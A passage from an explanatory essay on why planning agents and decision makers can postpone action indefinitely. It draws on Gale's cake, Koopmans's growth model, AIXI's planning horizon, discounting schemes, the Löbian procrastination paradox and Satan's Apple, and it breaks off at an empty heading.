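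We also can't expect a usable ranking of all streams. Jonsson cites Luc Lauwers's result that, for streams containing only 0s and 1s, no ranking that compares every pair, prefers higher streams and ignores swaps can be explicitly defined. Shiell (2005) notes in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that economists have proved such rankings exist, but the proofs do not construct one.

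### Gale's cake

In a version of the procrastination problem known to economists, someone has to decide how fast to eat a cake that never grows or spoils. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, credit Gale with showing that a single eater who doesn't discount has no optimal plan.

Suppose that a serving of size c gives a wellbeing of √c, so that small servings give more wellbeing for their size. If someone eats a cake of size 1 evenly over T days, each serving is 1/T and the total wellbeing is

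T × √(1/T) = √T.

Four days give a total of 2, a hundred days give 10, and ten thousand days give 100. As T grows, each daily serving shrinks towards 0, so the plans approach eating nothing, which gives a total of 0.

Unlike in the cash-out problem, some plans without randomisation have an infinite total. Suppose the eater's serving on day t is proportional to 1/t², which gives about 61 per cent of the cake on day 1, 15 per cent on day 2 and 7 per cent on day 3. The servings add up to the whole cake, but the wellbeing on day t is about 0.78/t, and these amounts add up to infinity. This plan overtakes every plan that finishes the cake by a fixed day, but it takes about 10^55 days to catch up with the plan that finishes the cake in ten thousand days.

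The eater can still improve on this plan by splitting the servings of the first two days evenly, which raises the combined wellbeing of those days from about 1.17 to 1.23 and changes nothing afterwards. No plan is maximal, because the same change improves any plan with two unequal servings, and the only plan with equal servings every day is to eat nothing. A finite cake can't supply infinitely many equal servings of any positive size.

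Discounting does produce a best plan. With wellbeing of √c, the eater eats a fraction 1 − γ² of the remaining cake each day. That fraction is 19 per cent if γ = 0.9, about 2 per cent if γ = 0.99 and 0.02 per cent if γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, these plans also approach eating nothing.

The limit of the best plans for longer and longer lifetimes is sometimes a best policy. Cai and Nitta give conditions under which it is optimal by a version of the overtaking criterion, and apply their result to a model of economic growth. In an example from Flesch and colleagues, an agent receives 0 for as long as it waits. It can take 1 at any date, but then loses 3 in every later period. If it knows when its life will end, it should take the 1 in the last period. As the lifetime grows, these plans approach waiting for ever, which overtakes every other policy because taking the 1 brings endless losses.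 In the cake problem, by contrast, the limiting plan leaves the whole cake uneaten, although each finite plan uses it all up.

Mitra and Sorger show that competition can restore a solution when several people share the cake without discounting, each choosing daily how much to take. With utility √c and three people, there is an equilibrium in which each eats a quarter of the remaining cake every day. The other two together take half of the cake each day, so anyone who saves some loses half of it to them the next day. This reduces the benefit of saving enough that a quarter is the best amount to take.

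In this outcome, each person's wellbeing adds up to only 1. If they instead divided the cake into three equal shares and each ate their share evenly over twelve days, each would get 2. Two people are not enough to produce an equilibrium of this kind with √c.

### The indefinitely postponed splurge

Tjalling Koopmans met the same difficulty in a model of a whole economy with a growing population. Part of each year's output goes to consumption, and the rest adds to capital. In *On the concept of optimal economic growth* (Koopmans, 1965), he looked for the path that maximises the sum of wellbeing per head over time. An optimal path exists if the discount rate is zero or positive, but not if it is negative. Weighting each generation's wellbeing by its size has the same effect as a negative discount rate, because later generations are larger.

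No path is then optimal. Suppose the economy is at the highest level of consumption per head that it can sustain, and everyone gives up a small amount for a short time. Koopmans shows that any later generation can consume the proceeds, and that each of its members then gets as much extra as each member of the present generation gave up. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, waiting 70 years doubles the number of people who benefit, and waiting 700 years multiplies it by about a thousand. In Koopmans's words, it will "always increase utility to delay still further". This is the cash-out problem with r(n) = g^n and g = 1.01.

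Shiell reports that Koopmans later called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The reward for saving grows with the number of people who will share in the splurge. Since waiting always brings more people, the splurge never comes and, in the limit, society saves everything.

Koopmans took this as a reason not to choose ethical principles without first working out their consequences. He warned that someone who adopts principles while ignoring the facts may end up looking for "a nonexistent optimum". In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans 1975), he likewise argued that we should not decide whether to discount entirely in advance, because most decision makers will first want to know what an objective would make them do.

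His result shows that we can't both weight everyone equally and be sure that an optimal path exists, but it doesn't follow that we should give up equal weights. Someone can keep them and accept that the resulting ranking has no best path, but will then need some other way to decide when to stop.

Shiell instead proposes ruling out every path on which consumption per head ever falls. Consumption falls when a splurge ends, so this rule excludes splurges and removes the reason to save for one. In Koopmans's model an optimal path then exists even when every person has equal weight, and consumption on it rises towards the highest sustainable level.

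This remedy does not work for our two problems. In settle-or-improve, it still allows an agent to improve to any level and then settle there for good, and a higher level is always better. In the main cash-out problem, the reward falls back to 0 after any payment, so the rule forbids cashing out at any date from 2 onwards. The only two policies left are cashing out at date 1, for a payment of 0, and never acting.

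## Why do some agents plan to act and never do so?

Total reward and the overtaking criterion both rank never acting below cashing out at any date from 2 onwards. An agent that accepts this ranking can still end up never acting if it decides by comparing the two sides of the Bellman equation date by date, as we saw. The same can happen to an agent that plans for a finite lifetime and lets that lifetime grow, looks a fixed number of periods ahead and replans each period, or weights future rewards in a way that makes it change its mind later.

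### Longer and longer lifetimes

Suppose an agent finds the best policy for a lifetime of m periods, then lets m grow and adopts whatever policy these plans approach. As we saw, in the main cash-out problem it should cash out at date m, so the plans approach never acting. In settle-or-improve, the agent should do all its improving first, because rewards are larger at higher levels. If it improves up to level i, it has m − i + 1 periods left in which to collect, so its total reward is

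(m − i + 1)(1 − 1/i) = m + 2 − i − (m + 1)/i.

The agent's total reward is highest when i, the number of periods it spends improving, is close to √(m + 1), where m is its lifetime in periods. With a lifetime of 99 periods, the agent improves for nine periods and then collects 0.9 in each of the other 90, for a total of 81.

| Lifetime m | Cash-out date | Payment | Level at which the agent settles | Total reward | Reward per period |
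|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0.990 | 10 | 81 | 0.818 |
| 9,999 | 9,999 | 0.9999 | 100 | 9,801 | 0.980 |
| 999,999 | 999,999 | 0.999999 | 1,000 | 998,001 | 0.998 |
| Limit of these policies | never | 0 | never | 0 | 0 |

At any level, an agent keeps improving if its lifetime is long enough. At level 100, for example, it keeps improving if its lifetime is longer than 10,099 periods. So in settle-or-improve too, the plans approach never acting as lifetimes grow. In both problems, each longer plan earns a higher total reward than the last, but the policy they approach earns nothing. Cai and Nitta give conditions for such a limit to be optimal, but these can't hold in either problem because neither has an optimal policy under the overtaking criterion.

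Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives another example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. It gets a reward of 0 for each working day and 1 for each earned day off. If the agent lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. Repeatedly working for two days and taking four off would give it only 72 days off. One long stretch of work is better because each further day of work adds more days off than the day before. The tenth adds 19, and an eleventh would add 21 if the agent lived long enough to take them.

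An agent that lives 10,100 days should work for 100 days before its first day off, and one that lives about a million days should work for 1,000. The first day off keeps moving later as the lifetime grows, with no upper limit. An immortal agent works every day, never takes a day off, and gets a total reward of 0.

An immortal agent in this example could do well by working one day and taking one off, then working two and taking four off, then working three and taking nine off, and so on. Its average reward would be 0.875 after ten rounds and 0.985 after a hundred, and would approach 1, the highest possible. So this problem has a best policy under long-run average reward, and the agent does not follow it only because it follows the limit of the finite plans instead.

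### The horizon of AIXI

Hutter studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts without knowing what environment it is in. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. No computer could run it exactly. Hutter describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model and considers several ways to set it.

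If we know how long the agent will live, we can use that lifetime as the planning horizon, but we often decide how long to run an agent only after seeing how well it does. Geometric discounting replaces the lifetime with another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ), and letting γ approach 1 brings back the problem with long lifetimes. The horizon could instead grow in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter suggests that people plan roughly this way, looking about as many years ahead as they have lived, but is uncomfortable building such a limit into the theory.

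Hutter prefers a discount that gives date k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k. The horizon then grows faster than any computable function. The remaining option is to have no horizon and to choose at each date an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. Such an action always exists if there are finitely many actions, and the rule has no parameter to choose. But this rule makes the agent in the holiday example work for ever.

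AIXI would first have to learn the link between work and holidays, but would then plan in the same way. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter concluded that AIXI fails in this example if its lifetime is infinite. The later work says only that it probably fails.

Hutter leaves open whether any sufficiently large and simple horizon will do, such as 2^(2^16), or whether the horizon is a central problem for every system that plans. In the holiday example, an agent with that horizon would work for about 2^(2^15) days, a number with almost 10,000 digits, before its first day off. Hutter conjectures that an infinite horizon leads to correct behaviour in environments that satisfy certain separability conditions. The holiday example may violate them, because a reward can depend on work done arbitrarily long ago.

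### Looking a fixed number of periods ahead

An agent could instead count only the rewards in the current period and the next h − 1 periods. It makes the best plan for those h periods, takes the first step, and then plans again. With h = 10 in the main cash-out problem, the agent at date 1 plans to cash out at date 10 for 0.9. At date 2 its plan can include date 11, when cashing out pays 0.909, so it postpones cashing out until then. The planned date is always nine periods away, so the agent never cashes out.

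In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) describe an agent with a horizon of h = 2 that is offered payments of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The agent always intends to take the next payment, so it never takes one. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because an agent with h = 1,000,000 always plans to wait another 999,999 periods. An agent with h = 1 does better because it ignores the future and takes the first positive payment it is offered.

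An agent with a fixed lifetime does not postpone forever, because its last date does not move and it collects its reward then. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth. Endless postponement seems to be rarely a serious problem in those programs, presumably because few games have rewards that keep improving with delay.

In settle-or-improve, an agent with a fixed look-ahead does settle. As we saw, improving at level i pays for itself after i² − 1 later periods, and this agent has h − 1 later periods in view. Improving is therefore worthwhile if

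h > i²,

so the agent settles at the first level that is at least √h. Replanning can still change its plan slightly. With h = 85, the agent at level 1 plans to settle at level 9. When it gets there, it again has 85 periods in view instead of the 77 it had planned for, so it improves once more. At level 10 another improvement would not pay for itself within 85 periods, and the agent stays there for good.

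The agent behaves differently in the two problems because it gives up different amounts by delaying. In the cash-out problem, it loses nothing by waiting as long as its look-ahead includes a later date, which it always does. In settle-or-improve, the agent gives up a reward every time it improves. As the level rises, that reward approaches 1 and the benefit of another improvement shrinks. A penalty for waiting has the same effect in the cash-out problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per wait, an agent with any look-ahead of two or more periods cashes out at date 10.

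Geometric discounting also penalizes delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent with h = 2 cashes out at date 4, the same date as an agent that considers the whole future. Lattimore and Hutter prove a more general result for time-consistent weights with a finite sum. If an agent ignores everything more than N − 1 periods ahead, its loss from replanning, judged by its weights at date 1, is at most the sum of the weights of dates N to 2N − 2. For γ = 0.9 and N = 50, this bound is about 0.057. Without discounting, the bound is N − 1, which is uninformative in the cash-out problem because the agent can't lose more than 1.

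*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in controllers for simulated robots, called "horizon-reset procrastination". A common way to train such a controller is to score only how close the robot is to its goal at the end of the plan. But the deadline moves back whenever the controller carries out the first part of a plan and then makes a new one. In many cases the robot repeatedly approaches the goal and puts off arriving. Unlike in the cash-out problem, arriving later brings no extra reward, but the training objective gives no credit for arriving early.

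Their remedy uses recorded movements in which the robot reached a given state after a known number of steps, and trains the controller to reach that state in the same number of steps and then stay there. On the PushT task, the new controller succeeded in 94 per cent of trials when it replanned after every group of actions, and in 88 per cent when it carried out five groups first. A standard search method succeeded in 34 per cent of trials when it replanned after every group, but in 90 per cent when it carried out all five groups in its plan. We would expect this if replanning delays arrival by moving the deadline, although frequent replanning might also hurt the search method for other reasons.

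### When later selves disagree

With geometric discounting, each period of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ, so the relative weights of two future dates never change. Hyperbolic discounting instead gives a reward that is d periods away the weight 1/(1 + κd), where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 1, a reward loses half its weight if we delay it from today to tomorrow, but only a twelfth if we delay it from ten days away to eleven. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this reversal.

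Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, tested the effect of discounting in a simulation. At each step, an agent can take a reward of 4 or move along a path that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 sends it back to the start of the path. The agent knows these rules from the start. It plans by sampling possible futures up to a fixed depth, which was ten steps for geometric and hyperbolic discounting and seven for power discounting. Power discounting gives a reward at date t the weight t^(−β), where β is greater than 1 and t counts from the start of the agent's life.

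| Discounting | Setting | Behaviour over 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ up to 0.4 | always takes the 4 | 792 |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 | always follows the path | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ below 1.8 | always follows the path | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | always takes the 4, but plans to start the path at the next step | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ above 1.8 | always takes the 4 | 792 |
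| Power | β = 1.01 | takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then gradually switches to the path | 15,412 |

At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then follow the path to the 1,000. Lamont and colleagues counted 200 actions that departed from the plan made one step earlier. They found none at any other setting, although with γ = 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two behaviours, probably because its search was not accurate enough to distinguish two options of similar value.

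This happens with a larger κ, such as 10. If we count only the next reward of 1,000, starting the path at once is worth 1,000/51, or 19.6. Taking the 4 and starting one step later is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or 20.4, so the agent postpones. It plans to start at the next step, because another 4 one step away is worth only 4/11 now. But at the next step that 4 is immediate, and the agent postpones again.

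This calculation does not explain why the agent procrastinated at κ = 1.8. At that setting, starting at once is worth 1,000/10 = 100, and postponing by one step is worth only 4 + 1,000/11.8 ≈ 88.7. Postponing is better only if κ is above about 8. The agent may have procrastinated because its search is approximate. Lamont and colleagues say that it behaves as theory predicts if the search has appropriate settings. The experiment therefore shows a planning agent that procrastinates, but it is weaker evidence about which values of κ cause this.

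Hyperbolic discounting does not make an agent wait for ever in the main cash-out problem. With κ = 0.01, the agent plans from the start to cash out at date 11, and does so. Hyperbolic discounting gives extra weight to immediate rewards, which the agent gets by acting in the cash-out problem but by putting off the path in the simulation.

### Which weights prevent a change of plan?

Lattimore and Hutter call an agent's weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are best at every date. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at date k gives to a reward at date t. They prove that the weights are time-consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number a such that

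d(k, t) = a × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

So the weights may change as the agent ages, but only by a common factor, which can't affect how it ranks policies. If the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, the agent will change its mind about some choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one.

Geometric discounting meets this condition. Power discounting and a fixed lifetime also meet it, because both attach weights to dates rather than delays. Hyperbolic discounting and a fixed look-ahead of two or more periods violate it. If the weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting guarantees consistency, as Strotz showed in 1955 for continuous time.

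An agent that doesn't discount is also time-consistent, because all its weights are 1. But in the cash-out problem, it has no best plan to keep to. Lattimore and Hutter guarantee that a best policy exists by assuming that the most an agent can expect to collect from date t onwards approaches 0 as t grows. In the undiscounted cash-out problem, that amount is always 1.

Power discounting does surprisingly well in settle-or-improve. As the agent ages, a one-period delay reduces a reward's weight by less, so the agent becomes more willing to improve now and collect at the higher level next period instead of collecting first. With β = 1.01, it leaves level 10 at date 100 and level 100 at about date 10,100. It never settles for good, but it spends longer collecting at each successive level, so its long-run average approaches the supremum of 1. Hutter proves more generally that if an agent's horizon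 grows in proportion to its age, the value it places on its future rewards and its average reward so far approach the same limit, provided either has one.

An agent with inconsistent weights can also avoid endless postponement by predicting what its later selves will do. Lattimore and Hutter treat the selves as players in a game, each choosing one action. Suppose the payments are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each self looks two periods ahead. The present self should wait if the next self will cash out, since that payment is larger. Otherwise it should cash out now, because it has no other payment in view.

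This leaves exactly two equilibria. Either the selves at odd dates would cash out, and the agent gets 1/2 at date 1, or the selves at even dates would, and it gets 2/3 at date 2. By the same reasoning, an agent that looks h periods ahead cashes out by date h. The first self would prefer the equilibrium with the later date, but the theory doesn't require the other selves to agree on it. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

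### Trusting a later self to press the button

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named a related puzzle in logic the "procrastination paradox". *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each date it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next date. It reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next date it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it does not need to press it now. It can use the same argument at every date, so it never presses the button.

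Unlike the payments in the cash-out problem, the payoff here does not grow, so pressing at once is already a best policy. The puzzle is more like the total-reward problem with a button that gives a reward of 1 whenever it is pressed. An agent facing that button can wait forever without any false beliefs, simply by breaking ties the wrong way. Yudkowsky's agent waits because it falsely comes to believe that someone will press the button. It trusts whatever its later self can prove, and that self trusts the selves after it in the same way.

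Fallenstein and Soares formalise an agent's trust in its later selves as an axiom that if a later self can prove a statement in the agent's own formal theory, the statement is true. This axiom implies that the theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a theory must be inconsistent. Löb's theorem shows that if a theory proves that a given statement is true whenever the theory can prove it, then the theory proves the statement. The agent can therefore prove that waiting is safe without any good reason to think so.

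If the agent uses standard set theory without this axiom, it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its own program, because it can't establish that the modified version will reason correctly. Fallenstein and Soares call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They want a solution that lets an agent approve safe changes without putting off the button press forever.

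One partial solution gives each successive self a weaker theory, which the previous self can safely trust. An agent that starts with the seventh theory can hand over to a later self only seven times. After that it has no weaker theory left and must press the button itself, so the limit works like a deadline. Another solution has no such limit, but it lets the agent trust its later selves only about statements that can be checked separately for each period, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". The claim that someone will eventually press the button is not of this kind, because no finite wait can refute it.

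Discounting makes the second solution more useful. The weights of all dates after T have a known sum, which limits how much the agent can gain or lose after T. A claim that one action's discounted value is at least as high as another's can then be restated as a series of claims about finite stretches of time.

The discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces the puzzle with probabilities in place of proofs. Each agent in an endless series must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Every agent can consistently be certain of this even though none of them ever presses. One participant compares the argument to a recursion without a base case, and notes that an agent does press the button if the series is finite. Another finds it hard to take a problem seriously if it arises only in infinite situations.

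A participant also suggests giving the agents goals under which very late actions matter little, as with discounting, but is unsure that we should want such goals. They would imply that, for some finite time t, a wonderful civilisation that ends at t is almost as good as one that lasts for ever.

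## Is each further wait rational if waiting for ever is worst?

The agents in the last section have reasons for waiting that we can criticise. Some keep moving their deadline or changing their minds, and Yudkowsky's agent trusts a false belief. Philosophers have asked the harder question of whether an agent could make no mistake at any date and still end up with the worst result.

### Satan's Apple

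Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, raise the question with a story. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve, who eats whatever she takes. God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many slices, but there is no penalty if she takes only finitely many. She cares more about staying in the Garden than about any amount of apple.

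Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numbers to the example. The first slice is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. To Eve, each slice is worth its share of the apple, and expulsion is worth −10. Satan offers the first slice after one minute and halves the wait before each later one, so he has offered them all after two minutes.

Taking a slice corresponds to waiting in the cash-out problem, and refusing one corresponds to cashing out.

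| Slices Eve takes | Eve's payoff | Counterpart in the main cash-out problem | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cash out at date 1 | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 | Cash out at date 2 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 | Cash out at date 11 | 0.909 |
| All | −9 | Never cash out | 0 |
| Only the even-numbered ones | −9.67 | None | – |

The last row has no counterpart because Eve can refuse a slice and still take later ones, while an agent can cash out only once.

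Satan persuades Eve with an argument that we can set out in four steps:

1. Whatever Eve does about the other slices, she does better to take this slice than to refuse it.
2. A rational agent chooses an option that is better whatever else happens.
3. So if Eve is rational, she takes this slice.
4. The same is true of every slice, so if Eve is rational, she takes them all and God expels her.

The first step is correct. If Eve takes only finitely many other slices, the first slice gives her an extra 1/2 and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, and the first slice still gives her an extra 1/2. Decision theorists say that taking the slice dominates refusing it.

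In the cash-out problem, the corresponding claim has an exception. Waiting at date 10 is better than cashing out if the agent cashes out at some later date. If it never does, it gets 0 instead of 0.9, with no slices to make up for the loss.

Another story from Arntzenius and colleagues is closer to the cash-out problem in this respect. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, because Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. Each time he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues think he reasons badly, because he evaluates each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. They introduce Satan's Apple because Eve does not make this mistake. Taking a slice is better for her even if she correctly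 predicts all her later choices.

### From each slice to all of them

Suppose first that Eve has to choose all her slices at once. If there were only 100 slices, and taking each one were better whatever she did about the rest, then taking all 100 would be best. We could start from any other selection and add the missing slices one at a time, improving it with each addition, until she had the whole apple after at most 100 additions.

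With infinitely many slices, Eve never reaches the whole apple by adding one slice at a time, so we can't infer the value of taking everything from the improvement each slice brings. The same is true of never acting and the gain from each further wait. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent choosing among infinitely many combinations need not choose the dominant option in each part. Refusing everything is better for Eve than taking everything, so rationality can't require her to take everything.

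The same step can fail without a special penalty. In another of their examples, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers a series of bets on which toss that will be. The first bet pays $3 if it is toss 1. The second loses $4 if it is toss 1 but pays $9 if it is toss 2. The third loses $10 if it is toss 2 but pays $21 if it is toss 3, and so on. The expected values of these three bets are $1.50, $0.25 and $0.125, and every later bet is favourable too. But a gambler who takes every bet is certain to lose $1. If the coin first lands tails on toss 2, for example, the gambler wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third.

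Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, suggests conditions under which an agent should choose the best option at each decision. Each decision must offer finitely many options, fixed in advance. The value of those options must depend on events unconnected with any other decision, and the overall outcome must be the sum of the separate outcomes. Satan's Apple fails the last condition because expulsion depends on the whole set of slices taken, not on any one slice. The cash-out problem also fails it, because waiting has no value of its own. Pruss is unsure how much the principle explains. It is complicated enough to seem ad hoc, and another of Pruss's paradoxes, which involves unlimited utilities, is a counterexample to it.

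The online essay *Trust in Bayes* compares such puzzles to false proofs in algebra, which usually hide a division by zero, and says that paradoxes of decision theory usually come from assuming an infinity. Making the apple finite does remove the difficulty. If there were 100 slices and God expelled Eve only for taking all of them, the last slice would not be worth taking once she had the other 99, so the first step of Satan's argument would be false. Arntzenius and colleagues would restrict decision theory to finite cases only as a last resort, because they think the restriction would be ad hoc and would not explain what the puzzles have in common.

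### What binding achieves

If Satan offers the slices one at a time, Eve must decide about each one separately, so she can't simply choose a good selection. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, what she should do depends partly on whether she can bind herself, that is, commit herself irrevocably to a course of action.

If she can, Eve might commit at the start to taking the first million slices and no others. She then gets almost the whole apple and stays in the Garden. Similarly, an agent in the main cash-out problem who commits to cashing out at date 1,000,000 is sure of 0.999999. Committing avoids the worst result, but there is no best date to commit to, because each of the infinitely many dates pays slightly less than the next.

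Eve's commitment also has to be perfectly reliable. If she still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later slice after binding herself, then with probability one she will take infinitely many, and God will expel her. In the cash-out problem, small lapses help. An agent that means to wait for ever, but has a one-in-ten-million chance of cashing out by accident at each date, will eventually cash out with probability one. Its expected payment is about 0.999998.

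A plan to stop after a million slices does not help Eve if she can revise it. When she has taken a million, the next one is still worth taking, so she has a good reason to abandon the plan. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, makes the same point about an agent that plans to stop after a vast number of profitable trades. The agent picked the number arbitrarily, so when it gets there it has no reason to care about the number and would rather make that many trades again.

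If Eve cannot bind herself, her choice depends on how she thinks it will influence her later choices. If she is sure that taking the first slice would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she is instead sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, rationality requires her to take every slice, even though this gets her expelled.

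To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless series of advisers who want only what is best for her. Each decides about one slice, alone in a cubicle. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, and we can even suppose the others have already decided. Refusing slice 37 would leave Eve with less apple and could not keep her in the Garden, so adviser 37 should recommend taking it, and every other adviser should do the same for their own slice.

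The paper rejects the idea that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even if no single choice in it is. It argues that people only ever face individual decisions, so a rule about whole sequences would give them no motive to act differently.

They apply the same view to a man called Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, and Fred says "0" every time. If he could have formed an intention at the start that made winning more likely, he was irrational not to. Otherwise, he made no irrational decision. An agent that never presses a button that always pays 1 is in a similar position, except that one press would be enough.

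On this account, Eve lacks a useful ability but not rationality, and her expulsion is no objection to the decision theory that she follows.

### Is inability to bind an excuse?

Meacham calls the general principle behind this defence the Binding Principle. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham shows that the principle has surprising consequences in other debates.

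One of these concerns the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist judges an action by what it would bring about, and an evidential decision theorist by how good an outcome the action is evidence for. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that always contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the prediction has already been made. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box and usually ends up with much more money.

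Causal decision theorists can answer that evidential ones do worse in other cases. In Arntzenius's 2008 case, an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win. An evidential decision theorist then always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less, and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

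The Binding Principle undermines this answer. An evidential decision theorist that could bind itself would commit to the Yankees before hearing the predictor, so the principle excuses its losses. But the principle doesn't excuse the causal decision theorist's poor result in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, because no commitment could then affect the prediction. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists.

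The principle can also help defend causal decision theory. Meacham describes a man halfway between two cities, each an hour's walk away. The man wants to rest as soon as possible, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours. He believes that Death has probably predicted which city he will go to and will be waiting there. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is in it, so he turns back towards the other. If he follows causal decision theory, he wastes four hours this way. A man who could bind himself would pick a city and walk there, so under the principle the wasted hours are not an objection to the theory.

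Meacham argues that we should reject the principle, although these consequences make it an appealing defence of standard decision theory. Meacham objects that an agent who can bind itself faces a different problem. Showing that Eve would have done well in another situation does not defend a theory that gives her bad advice in this one. An omniscient agent would also avoid many bad results, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to other agents on that ground.

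The excuse isn't fair, because some decision rules can help an agent that can't bind itself. One is Meacham's cohesive decision theory. An agent that follows it compares complete strategies using its initial beliefs and values, then at each date does what the best strategy prescribes, which is in effect what it would have bound itself to do. When no act is best by standard decision theory, Meacham allows any act whose value is close enough to the supremum. If we allow the same for strategies, Eve may stop after 100 slices without binding herself.

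The rule permits Eve to stop but does not require it. In the main cash-out problem, suppose we allow any strategy worth at least 0.999. Cashing out at date 1,000 is then acceptable, but so is cashing out at any later date. Whatever date the agent has reached, waiting is part of some acceptable strategy, so it could wait for ever without breaking the rule at any date.

Meacham notes that theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and, under some conditions, require an agent to stop where it planned to. These theories would prevent endless waiting, but their defenders have to explain why an arbitrary plan should outweigh a guaranteed improvement. Adviser 37 could raise a similar complaint about cohesive decision theory, since refusing the slice still does nothing to keep Eve in the Garden. Meacham's objection shows that we can't ignore Eve's expulsion when we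 compare decision theories, but it doesn't identify a slice that she was wrong to take.

### A comparison with money pumps

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace the problem to what they call discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in an endless sequence is better than the one before, but the choices converge to a limiting choice that is much worse than their values would suggest. Eve's payoff is 1/2 for one slice, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three, and it approaches 1 as she takes more, but taking every slice is worth −9. Both standard problems above have the same kind of drop.

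They compare Eve with an agent who has circular preferences. In Gustafsson's example, an academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. The academic prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, the academic prefers the full professorship to the associate one. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

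Eve's preferences are not circular, because we can rank all her options by giving each a single number. But like the academic, who needs three moves, she can start with an acceptable option, repeatedly move to a better one, and end up with a worse one than she started with. This takes her infinitely many moves.

Someone could also make money from an agent in the main cash-out problem by charging half of what each wait adds to the payment. The fee for waiting from date n to date n + 1 is then 1/(2n(n + 1)). Paying the fee and cashing out at the next date is always better than cashing out now, but an agent that waits for ever pays 1/2 in total and receives nothing.

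Bartha and colleagues examine solutions based on binding and on how an agent's beliefs about its own choices change as it deliberates. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. The premise of a money-pump argument is that someone can exploit an agent, and the conclusion is that the agent's preferences are irrational. If Eve's preferences are rational and someone can still exploit her, that conclusion doesn't follow. Bartha and colleagues' claim is conditional, so a philosopher who finds money pumps convincing could treat it as a reason to look for a better solution.

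Others use such cases against decision theory instead. Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends causal decision theory against two arguments of this sort. One difficulty for such arguments is that Eve knows in advance that every selection open to her is worse than some other. If that were enough to make a series of choices irrational, everything she could do would be irrational, including stopping after a million slices.

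### What the agent can foresee

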